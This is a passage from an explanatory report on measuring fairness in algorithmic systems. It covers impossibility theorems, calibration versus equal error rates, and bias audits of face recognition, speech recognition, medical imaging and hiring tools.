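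The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. In the lending example, x must equal 1.5 × (1 − y) for group A and 0.43 × (1 − y) for group B. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. For any less accurate score, at least one of them must differ between the groups. For instance, if repayers average 0.8 in both groups, defaulters must average 0.30 in A and 0.09 in B.

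When groups have equal base rates, the two equations are identical and the conditions no longer conflict, though a score can still fail them. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets the conditions, but such a score is useless for choosing between applicants.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof applies however the score is produced, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limits as a neural network. When base rates differ, demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, and with equal average scores for people with the same outcome.

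### Relaxing the requirements

Since a system cannot satisfy all the conditions at once, several researchers have asked how many it can satisfy. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found that a calibrated system can meet only one further constraint. A lender can equalise the average scores of repayers across groups, or those of defaulters, or a weighted sum of the two errors. To do this, it has to make the scores less accurate for the group with the smaller error. It replaces the scores of a random share of that group with the group's base rate, which preserves calibration but discards information.

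Suppose repayers have an average score of 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B. The lender can lower the average for A's repayers to 0.7 by giving a random half of A's applicants a score of 0.6, regardless of their records. This would raise the average for A's defaulters from 0.30 to 0.45, while the average for B's defaulters would stay at 0.13, so the gap between the two groups' defaulters would nearly double. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no method does better unless someone finds more accurate scores. They were unhappy with the result, since few doctors or judges would accept a method that randomly hides a person's risk, and suggested that it may be wiser to pick one goal.

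Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more hopeful because practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV, in whole percentage points, that two groups could have. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points between the groups, instead of none, raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With gaps of up to 5 points, many combinations remained when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and more remained when the base rates were near 50% or the model was more accurate.

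A sufficiently accurate lending model could pass with a 5-point tolerance even though the base rates are 30 points apart. If it approved 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in A, and 85% of repayers and 5% of defaulters in B, the predictive values would be 92% and 88%. But a 5-point gap is large when the rates are small, and defaulters in A would be twice as likely to get a loan as defaulters in B.

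Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three criteria. In the mathematics paper of a Ukrainian school-leaving exam, the base rates were 40% for rural students and 28% for urban ones, and such selections existed at any size from 5% to 90% of the students. In the German paper, where the base rates were 27% and 9%, none existed. None existed for boys and girls in the Ukrainian-language paper either, although their base rates, 11% and 4%, were closer together than those in the mathematics paper. The search used the true outcomes, which a working model would not have, so a model might be unable to find a fair selection even where one exists.

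*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) proposes requiring calibrated scores and equal error rates for the decisions. The lending example meets both requirements if approved applicants score 0.857 in A and 0.632 in B, and refused applicants score 0.273 in A and 0.097 in B. Each score is the share of those applicants who would repay, so the scores are calibrated within groups. Any threshold between 0.273 and 0.632 reproduces the original decisions, which already have equal error rates.

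This works only if the lender's threshold falls in that range. A lender that needs an 82% chance of repayment would approve nobody in B. Predictive parity also still fails. Reich and Vijaykumar applied a more refined version to COMPAS and removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. However, their method has to randomise some scores, and the resulting decisions differ from those the most accurate score would support.

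### What a checklist can certify

Testing many criteria in response to these conflicts cannot establish that a system is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist is enough. In their framework, a criterion compares two groups' averages of some quantity calculated from people's data, such as whether the model approves them. Unless the groups' data have exactly the same distribution, some other quantity will have different averages, however many comparisons have already come out equal and even if the groups have equal base rates.

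For example, a lender might approve both groups at the same rate and lend both the same average amount, $10,000. Every loan to one group could be for $10,000, while half the loans to the other are for $1,000 and half are for $19,000. An auditor could catch this by also testing the spread of loan sizes, but some other difference could remain. Well-chosen criteria reduce the largest difference that can go undetected, though in the worst case they can't reduce it to zero.

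An infinite checklist can check narrower properties, such as whether scores have the same distribution in both groups, whether they do so among people with the same outcome, or whether each score means the same thing in both groups. But Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no useful score except a perfect one has any two of these properties. This result recovers the earlier theorems. Even before those theorems, researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had found that their definitions of fairness were incompatible.

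Under the theorem, every difference between the groups counts as a possible unfairness. The comparison that fails may be one that nobody has reason to care about, such as the average of an odd formula involving age and postcode. An auditor can still check the criteria that matter for a particular use.

### Fairness against accuracy

Fairness metrics can also conflict with accuracy. If a lender already makes the decisions that best serve its aims, any rule that changes those decisions must make it meet those aims less well. Berk and colleagues conclude that, except in trivial cases, nobody can maximise fairness and accuracy together.

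The size of the loss varies. Reich and Vijaykumar used American survey data to predict which households would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility bills, as a stand-in for loan repayment. A lender using the most accurate score would approve 80% of the reliable payers with higher education and 66% of those with at most a secondary education. Requiring equal true positive rates brought both figures to 73% and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Leaving out sensitive data, a common alternative meant to be fair, raised the loss by 14% and lowered the approval rates for reliable payers in the two groups to 60% and 52%.

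The trade-off also assumes that the lender starts with the best possible model, which few lenders do. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and others on four public-policy problems, in which evening out false negative rates barely reduced precision. Rodolfa and others suggest this was because each programme had a fixed number of places, so only the top of the ranking mattered. Accuracy is also measured against recorded outcomes, so if the records are biased, a fairness rule can lower measured accuracy while improving the decisions.

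### The case for calibration

The theorems show that a choice is necessary but give no reason to prefer one metric. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that calibration matters and that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his example, a teacher grades two class sections by the same rubric. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In each section, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives are wrong, which makes 2 mistaken Bs in section 1 and 4 in section 2. The teacher therefore gives a mistaken B to 10% of the papers that deserved an A in section 1 and 40% in section 2.

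A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the grade. But Long argues that the student has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where the teacher would have read his paper the same way. Long concludes that if nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, the gap in false positive rates is not an unfairness between groups. He adds that equal rates would require the teacher to be more lenient in section 2 or harsher in section 1, simply because of who else is in the section.

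Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel defend a similar position by arguing that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group. Suppose an official knows everyone's exact risk and flags anyone above 50%. In the first group, half the people have a 75% risk and half have a 25% risk. In the second, the two halves have risks of 55% and 45%. The base rate is 50% in both groups, and the official treats equal risks equally. Yet the false positive rate is 25% in the first group and 45% in the second, because the second group's flagged members are closer to the threshold. The philosopher Brian Hedden makes the same kind of argument using coins of known bias, where prejudice could hardly explain the gap.

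The weak point in the grading argument is its assumption that the student's paper would be the same in either section, because a defendant's record might differ between groups. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, a resident may have arrests that the same behaviour elsewhere would not have produced, and so has a reason to prefer being in the other group. Long accepts that a calibrated procedure can be unfair if it is needlessly inaccurate or if someone chose it to disadvantage a group. He also accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly, for instance because detaining many harmless people may damage a whole community.

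### The case for equal error rates

Advocates of equal error rates focus on the harm to people wrongly flagged as high risk. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which flagged defendants receive a longer penalty. Among defendants who are not rearrested, the expected difference in penalty between two groups is then the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a COMPAS flag added 12 months, Black defendants who were not rearrested would serve about two and a half months more on average than their White counterparts, and equal predictive values would not remove that difference.

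The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that predictive values concern what to believe about a person, whereas error rates concern how to treat them. Loi and Heitz (2022) write in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that this argument applies when unequal error rates imply that how much wrongly punishing someone matters, relative to wrongly sparing them, depends on their group. The COMPAS figures look like such a case, because the score wrongly flagged about 1.5 Black defendants for every Black reoffender it missed, but only about 0.8 White defendants for every White reoffender it missed.

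However, that ratio is poor evidence of how anyone weighs the two mistakes, because it also changes with the base rate. In the parole example by Berk and colleagues, the error rates are the same for women and men, but more of the men fail on parole. The model therefore makes two wrong predictions of success for every wrong prediction of failure among men, but only one among women, even though the weight given to each mistake is the same for both groups.

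Equalising error rates also usually requires separate thresholds for different groups, so officials treat two people with the same estimated risk differently. Loi and Heitz find the thought experiments very persuasive in showing that fairness does not always require equal error rates. They point out that this does not refute Hellman's weaker claim, because unequal error rates can be a warning sign without being unfair in every case.

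### When the base rates are in doubt

A third group of critics questions the recorded base rates that both camps accept. COMPAS's supporters and opponents measured it against new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 25%. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier, although both reoffend at the same rate, and some of the "false positives" in the second group will be people who reoffended without being arrested.

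Data-handling mistakes can also make base rates wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year dataset included some reoffenders who should have been excluded under its own cutoff date. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome and doesn't depend on how common that outcome is.

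Nobody can observe the true rate of reoffending, so it is unclear how large a correction this view requires. Even a perfect correction might leave the base rates unequal, and the theorems would then still apply. Long agrees that COMPAS is probably miscalibrated as a measure of crime, but thinks the remedy is to correct that measure. He argues that equalising false positive rates helps the disadvantaged group in this case because that group also has the higher recorded base rate, but could hurt the disadvantaged group in other cases.

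### Questions that settle the choice

Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve for a particular use. One consideration is whether a positive prediction leads to a penalty or to help. When a prediction can put someone in jail, false positive rates are worth examining because the people at risk of injustice are those wrongly flagged. False negative rates matter more if the prediction gets struggling students extra tutoring, since the injustice is to the students it misses. Long imagines paying a cash benefit to people at high risk of arrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

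The choice of metric also depends on who acts on the score. A judge who reads it alongside a case file needs it to be calibrated, meaning that a given score implies the same risk for every group. Otherwise, she has a reason to adjust it by race. If software automatically turns scores into decisions using a threshold, the error rates at that threshold describe more directly what happens to people. Loi and Heitz argue that the importance of calibration depends on how the scores are used. Uncalibrated scores in a recommendation system can leave one group worse off, but they also construct a case in which uncalibrated scores harm neither group because the error rates are equal.

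Someone must also decide how bad each mistake is. If wrongly detaining a person is twice as bad as wrongly releasing one, and correct decisions do no harm, detention makes sense only when the person's risk exceeds two in three. Detention may do more damage in one community than in another, for example if more of its families depend on a single income. That would justify a higher threshold for members of that community, whatever their base rate. The recorded outcome, such as a new arrest, also may not be the one that matters.

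An agency that distributes several kinds of help needs to know how much each group could gain. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) examines services for homeless households. One fairness standard compares how much better off each group is than with the least helpful service, and another compares how far each group falls short of its best option. Suppose the best service would raise families' chances of leaving homelessness by 30 percentage points over the least helpful one, and single people's by 10. If the agency raises both by 8 points, the groups are equal by the first standard, but by the second, families fall 22 points short and single people 2. In real records, the two standards disagreed about whether the allocation favoured households with children or those without.

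Finally, the size of the conflict depends on the base rates. A lender can estimate it before building a model by putting those rates into Chouldechova's equation. In the lending example, matching PPV and TPR made the false positive rates differ by 14 points. With base rates of 31% and 29%, they would differ by about half a point, and the choice between these metrics would hardly matter.

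## Testing recognition systems: faces, speech and medical images

A tester can usually check a recognition system's output against a known answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person or which words a recording contains. A lender, by contrast, rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Bias in recognition systems therefore appears mainly as unequal error rates, which are harder to defend as a real difference between groups than unequal approval rates are.

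### How to set up the test

The test set needs enough people from every group, and a sample that mirrors the population may include too few people from a small minority. The tester should also report the worst group's result next to the average. Group labels need care too, because most race and gender labels in image datasets are annotators' guesses rather than self-descriptions by the people pictured (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024, *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*).

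Testers should count each type of error separately, because a system may overlook members of one group and wrongly flag members of another. If the system uses a threshold, they should set it to the value used in practice. Using a different threshold for each group could remove a gap in error rates during testing that would return in use. The test photos or recordings should also be as poor in quality as those the system receives in use.

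### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Before 2018, the standard collections of test faces consisted mostly of light-skinned people. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran the photos through three commercial programs that guess a person's sex. These were the error rates:

| Program | Everyone | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
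|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% |

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the same three companies' programs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after each company had released a new version. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, misclassified about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men.

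The companies had closed much of the gap within about a year, so the gap was not a fixed limit of the technology. The improvement reached the worst-served group, but mainly at companies that had faced public criticism. Those companies also knew which test they had failed, and a program can improve more on one set of photos than on faces in general. More recent results for age estimation, a related task, are encouraging. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that average errors and group disparities were falling among the newest programs (*NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*).

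### False matches and missed matches

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. A face-recognition program turns each photo into a list of numbers, uses the lists to calculate how similar two photos are, and declares a match if the similarity score reaches a threshold. A false match links photos of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

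A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error that harm different people. A missed match locks an owner out of their phone, while a false match in a police search may make an innocent person a suspect. The errors also have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of the agency's face-recognition tests. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people photographs them at a bad angle. False matches occur even with excellent photos because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from certain groups, possibly because the training data contained too few faces from those groups. Better cameras would therefore reduce missed matches but leave much of the gap between groups in false matches.

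In its large 2019 study, NIST found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates often varied by a factor of less than 3. Most algorithms showed some difference between groups. But NIST noted that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate, so buyers did not have to give up accuracy to get smaller gaps.

For its ongoing tests of one-to-one matching, NIST compares photos of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. These pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones, and an impostor would probably choose someone similar. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match. It then reports the lowest and highest rates for any group and the ratio between them. Verihubs' *NIST Face Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), a vendor's guide to the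 tests, quotes an example from a 2022 NIST report. At one threshold, the false match rate was 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 35, or about 700 times as high, for Nigerian women over 65.

Ratios can also exaggerate differences between groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that the absolute error rates in the 2019 study were low for nearly everyone. One algorithm falsely matched 0.025% of pairs of Black men and 0.1% of pairs of Black women, a fourfold difference between two low rates. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, this creates a problem for NIST because an algorithm with almost no errors for one group and few for another can score worse on a ratio than one with many errors for both.

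The industry's argument works for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but is much weaker for searching a database. If a search compares one photo with N others, and each comparison has a false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^N

When a face is searched against a million photos at a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, the chance of at least one false match is about 10%. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, the chance is 63%. Some search algorithms do not work as a series of independent comparisons, so NIST says they need separate tests.

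In the newest results, accuracy has improved rapidly, but gaps between demographic groups remain. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reported that its August 2026 entry for NIST's search test made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry, and that it ranked in the top tier for fairness in false positives. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that differences between groups in one-to-one matching persisted even as the leading algorithms changed. In slides, Grother, a scientist at NIST, describes the accuracy gains as broad and durable and warns that organisations may keep using old algorithms.

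### A police search system at five thresholds

British police use of facial recognition is an example of that risk. Police search the Police National Database of custody photos for faces from CCTV, phones and social media, about 25,000 times a month according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The government commissioned a test of the search software, made by Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025. By then, police had version 5.5 while the current one was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, which also reported that Cognitec said later upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

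The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photos of 401 volunteers, who stated their own ethnicity. Testers searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photos, divided roughly equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. A search is a true positive if the person is in the database and the system returns the right match, and a false positive if the person is not in the database and the system returns anyone.

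| Threshold | True positive rate, all | False positive rate, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

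The last four columns also show false positive rates. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches (99.9%) for people who were in the database. For anyone else, a search without a threshold always returns a wrong candidate.

Reporting by race alone would have hidden how high the false positive rate was for Black women. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for all Black volunteers, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The size of the gap between Black and White women also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. When the threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of Black women's rate to White women's falls from about 100 to 5, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

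A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives for every group, but the gap between groups reappeared in missed matches. The software found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers, with Black men lowest at 83%. A threshold of 0.85 was a reasonable compromise on these photos, since every group's true positive rate was above 95% and the differences in false positives were not statistically significant. But the photos were mostly sharp and well framed. Blurred CCTV images can produce lower scores even for correct matches, so the best threshold for real searches may be different.

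In a search of this kind, a false positive harms someone in the database who resembles the suspect and usually belongs to the same group. The mix of people police search for therefore also affects which groups are harmed. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for matched the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. With a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the false top candidates, though they account for 7% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, against 69% of arrests. Black women would make up 9%, compared with 37% when the searches covered all groups equally. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

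Police knew about the bias before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that an earlier review by the same laboratory reached police chiefs in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The lost leads must have included both correct and false matches, but the reported figures do not separate them, so it is unclear how much useful evidence was lost.

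### The replacement and live cameras

The government has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found a range of thresholds at which the algorithm made no errors for any group. The gaps returned outside that range. A setting with an overall false positive rate of 2% gave rates of 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. At a similar overall rate of 2.7%, the Cognitec software had given rates of 9.9% and 0.1% for the same groups. The gap in false positives is much smaller with the new algorithm, but at a very strict threshold it still found fewer Black women (90%) than Black men (95%).

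The perfect score comes from a small sample. The test found no false matches among 60 Black women, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Good photos also helped the score. In November 2026, a police inspectorate reported that officers were searching with blurred images or images containing several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* story.

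Live face recognition compares people who walk past a camera with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software found 89% of them, and the laboratory judged it equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. However, the laboratory had only seven false alerts to analyse, from three people. Judging by the published rates, one Black woman accounted for five of the seven. This sample is too small to show that the groups face equal risks, but it suggests that the same person may trigger false alerts repeatedly.

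At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the differences became significant. For a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory expected a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women who passed the camera, compared with 1 in 1,900 people overall. Police guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000. With a watchlist of 1,800 faces the risk would be a tenth as high, and the laboratory judged the same algorithm equitable at the same threshold. A fairness result for live recognition is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the watchlist size.

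True positive rates followed a different pattern. At a threshold of 55, the software found 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, which could be due to chance. Test conditions contributed to this difference, because rates varied from 84% to 93% between days and more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest rate.

How often these errors harm anyone is disputed. Wilding and Boffey report that, by November 2025, police forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed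 the suspect was not pregnant. Police forces stress that trained officers check every match, but that safeguard failed in Woodruff's case. Bot Mutiny reports that some British investigators did not know a match was a lead and not evidence.

### Speech recognition

Testers measure speech recognition by word error rate (WER), which compares the program's transcript with a correct one:

WER = (S + D + I)/N

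Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words a speech recognition program replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "send the nurse to ward nine" and the program writes "send a nurse toward nine". It has replaced "the" and "ward" and left out "to", so it made three errors in six words, a WER of 50%. Added words can push the rate above 100%. WER gives every word the same weight, so losing "not" from a medical note counts no more than losing "the".

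In the best-known test of racial differences, *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Black men had the highest rate, 41%, and White women the lowest, 17%. The systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the clips from Black speakers and under 2% of those from White speakers. The gap remained when speakers of both races said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not fully explain it.

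Later models make far fewer errors on standard tests, but much of that improvement has not reached speakers with African accents. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) tested widely used models on English speech from 12 African countries, with more than 100 accents. The table below shows word error rates for six of these models. LibriSpeech is a standard test of audiobook recordings, AfriSpeech covers many African accents, and the last column comes from recordings of four African parliaments.

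| Model | LibriSpeech | AfriSpeech | Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 1.4% | 35.0% | 21.9% |
| Canary | 1.5% | 38.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.6% | 49.6% | 57.4% |
| Whisper Large | 2.0% | 26.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemini | 3.0% | 28.1% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 5.3% | 36.5% | 41.9% |

A buyer who relied on the standard test would choose Parakeet, but Whisper Large makes a quarter fewer errors on AfriSpeech. The columns differ in more than accent. People in parliament speak without a script and interrupt each other, while audiobook readings are about as easy as speech gets for these programs. Awobade and colleagues note that the models may also have been trained on older test recordings, which would inflate their scores on them. The figures therefore show how badly a model may perform for African users, but not how much of the problem is due to accent. Koenecke and colleagues' comparison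 of similar interviews is better evidence on that point.

Larger models reduce errors more on some recordings than on others. The large version of Whisper made a third fewer errors than the medium version on LibriSpeech and the parliamentary recordings, but only 14% fewer on AfriSpeech. Errors hardly changed on two older collections of African-accented English.

The differences between African languages are wider still. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a word error rate (WER) of 16% in Swahili, 27% in Yoruba and 161% in Sesotho. Whisper Large had a WER of 63% in Swahili and 94% in Yoruba. Sahara v2, a research model, had the lowest rate in most of the languages, including 20% in Sesotho. Its developer, Intron, employs several of the researchers who ran the comparison, but the result shows that much lower error rates are possible in languages where the large companies' models fail.

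Tests should also cover recording conditions. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of over 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that phone-call compression degrades women's voices more than men's, which a test on studio recordings would miss. They also report that voice assistants often fail for people who stutter or have a medical condition that slurs their speech, and that dictation software makes more errors for doctors who are not native speakers, which can corrupt patients' records. Equal word error rates would not guarantee fairness, since a model may transcribe two speakers perfectly and still rate one of them lower.

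### Medical images

In medical imaging, researchers have concentrated on underdiagnosis, in which a model marks a sick patient as healthy. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients for whom the model reports no finding. In many settings, underdiagnosis matters more than a false alarm, because a patient who gets a false alarm will usually see a doctor, while a sick patient whom the model clears may wait longer for treatment.

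In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-Served Patient Populations* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays, about 700,000 images in total. The networks more often underdiagnosed women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. Rates were higher still for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have fewer false alarms, so the networks leaned towards calling these patients healthy rather than simply being less accurate for them.

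Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected in *Potential Sources of Dataset Bias Complicate Investigation of Underdiagnosis by Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) that the test data could share the flaws of the training data. The diagnoses treated as correct came from software that processed radiologists' written reports, and both the software and the radiologists can be wrong. Suppose a model catches 90 of every 100 sick patients in both groups, but the records for group B also list 20 healthy people as sick. If the model correctly clears those 20, its measured underdiagnosis rate is 10% in group A and 25% in group B, although it serves both equally well. Errors in the records can also hide underdiagnosis. If radiologists overlooked disease in group B, the records list those patients as healthy, and the model's failure to spot their disease is not counted as an error.

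Newer models learn from X-rays paired with written reports, without needing a separate label for each disease. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yuzhe Yang, Yujia Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on five X-ray collections from several countries. The models matched board-certified radiologists in overall accuracy but underdiagnosed women and Black patients more often than the radiologists did. Black women fared worst, and about half of those with conditions such as an enlarged heart went undiagnosed. Because the radiologists read the same images, their results show that more even diagnoses were possible. The internal representations of the X-rays also contained substantial information about patients' race, sex and age.

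False alarm rates can also differ between groups. *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm in Interpreting Negative Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Studies* (Nguyen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial program on breast scans from 4,855 women without cancer, including substantial numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. An unnecessary follow-up does less harm than a missed cancer, but it means more scans, possible biopsies and weeks of worry.

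Some evidence suggests that better models narrow these gaps. *Demographic Bias in Misdiagnosis by Computational Pathology Models* (Vaidya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined programs that classify tumours from images of tissue. It measured how often a program ranks a patient who has a condition above one who does not. With standard methods, this figure was lower for Black patients than for White patients by 3 percentage points in classifying types of breast cancer, 11 points in classifying types of lung cancer, and 16 points in predicting a mutation in brain tumours. Larger models trained on many unlabelled images reduced the gaps more than standard bias remedies did on the weaker models, but did not close them.

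## Testing systems that select people for jobs, loans and services

A selection system decides who gets an interview or a loan, or who is investigated for fraud. Nobody learns how rejected loan or job applicants would have done, and employers may not record how well the people they hired did. Auditors therefore rely mainly on selection rates. The same tests apply whether the decision comes from a deep neural network, a simpler statistical model or a human recruiter.

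### The four-fifths rule and its significance test

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. It applies to the impact ratio. If group g has the selection rate s_g and the most-selected group has the rate s_h, the ratio is

r = s_g / s_h

A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantially lower selection rate. Small samples often produce low ratios by chance, so auditors add a significance test. With n_g and n_h applicants in the two groups, they first calculate the selection rate for both groups together:

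p̂ = (s_g × n_g + s_h × n_h) / (n_g + n_h)

They then divide the gap between the groups by the typical gap that chance would produce if both had the same underlying rate:

z = (s_h − s_g) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_g + 1/n_h))

If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction only 5% of the time when z is 1.96. A procedure shows adverse impact if r is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. These invented cases show why both conditions matter:

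| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 1.34 | No, could be chance |
| 100 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 2.12 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 60% and 57% | 0.95 | 4.31 | No, gap too small |

The four-fifths rule, which checks whether one group's selection rate is at least 80% of another's, is lenient when selection rates are high. If an employer advances 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92 and the procedure passes, although the employer rejects the second group five times as often. The rule is strict when rates are low, so a procedure that selects 2.0% of one group and 1.5% of another fails. A procedure that fails is not necessarily illegal, because the employer can still defend it as necessary for the job.

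### One vendor and 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to real decisions by pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The games measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

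The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, so a hiring manager was unlikely to consider anyone the model did not recommend.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications sent to those positions |
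|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |

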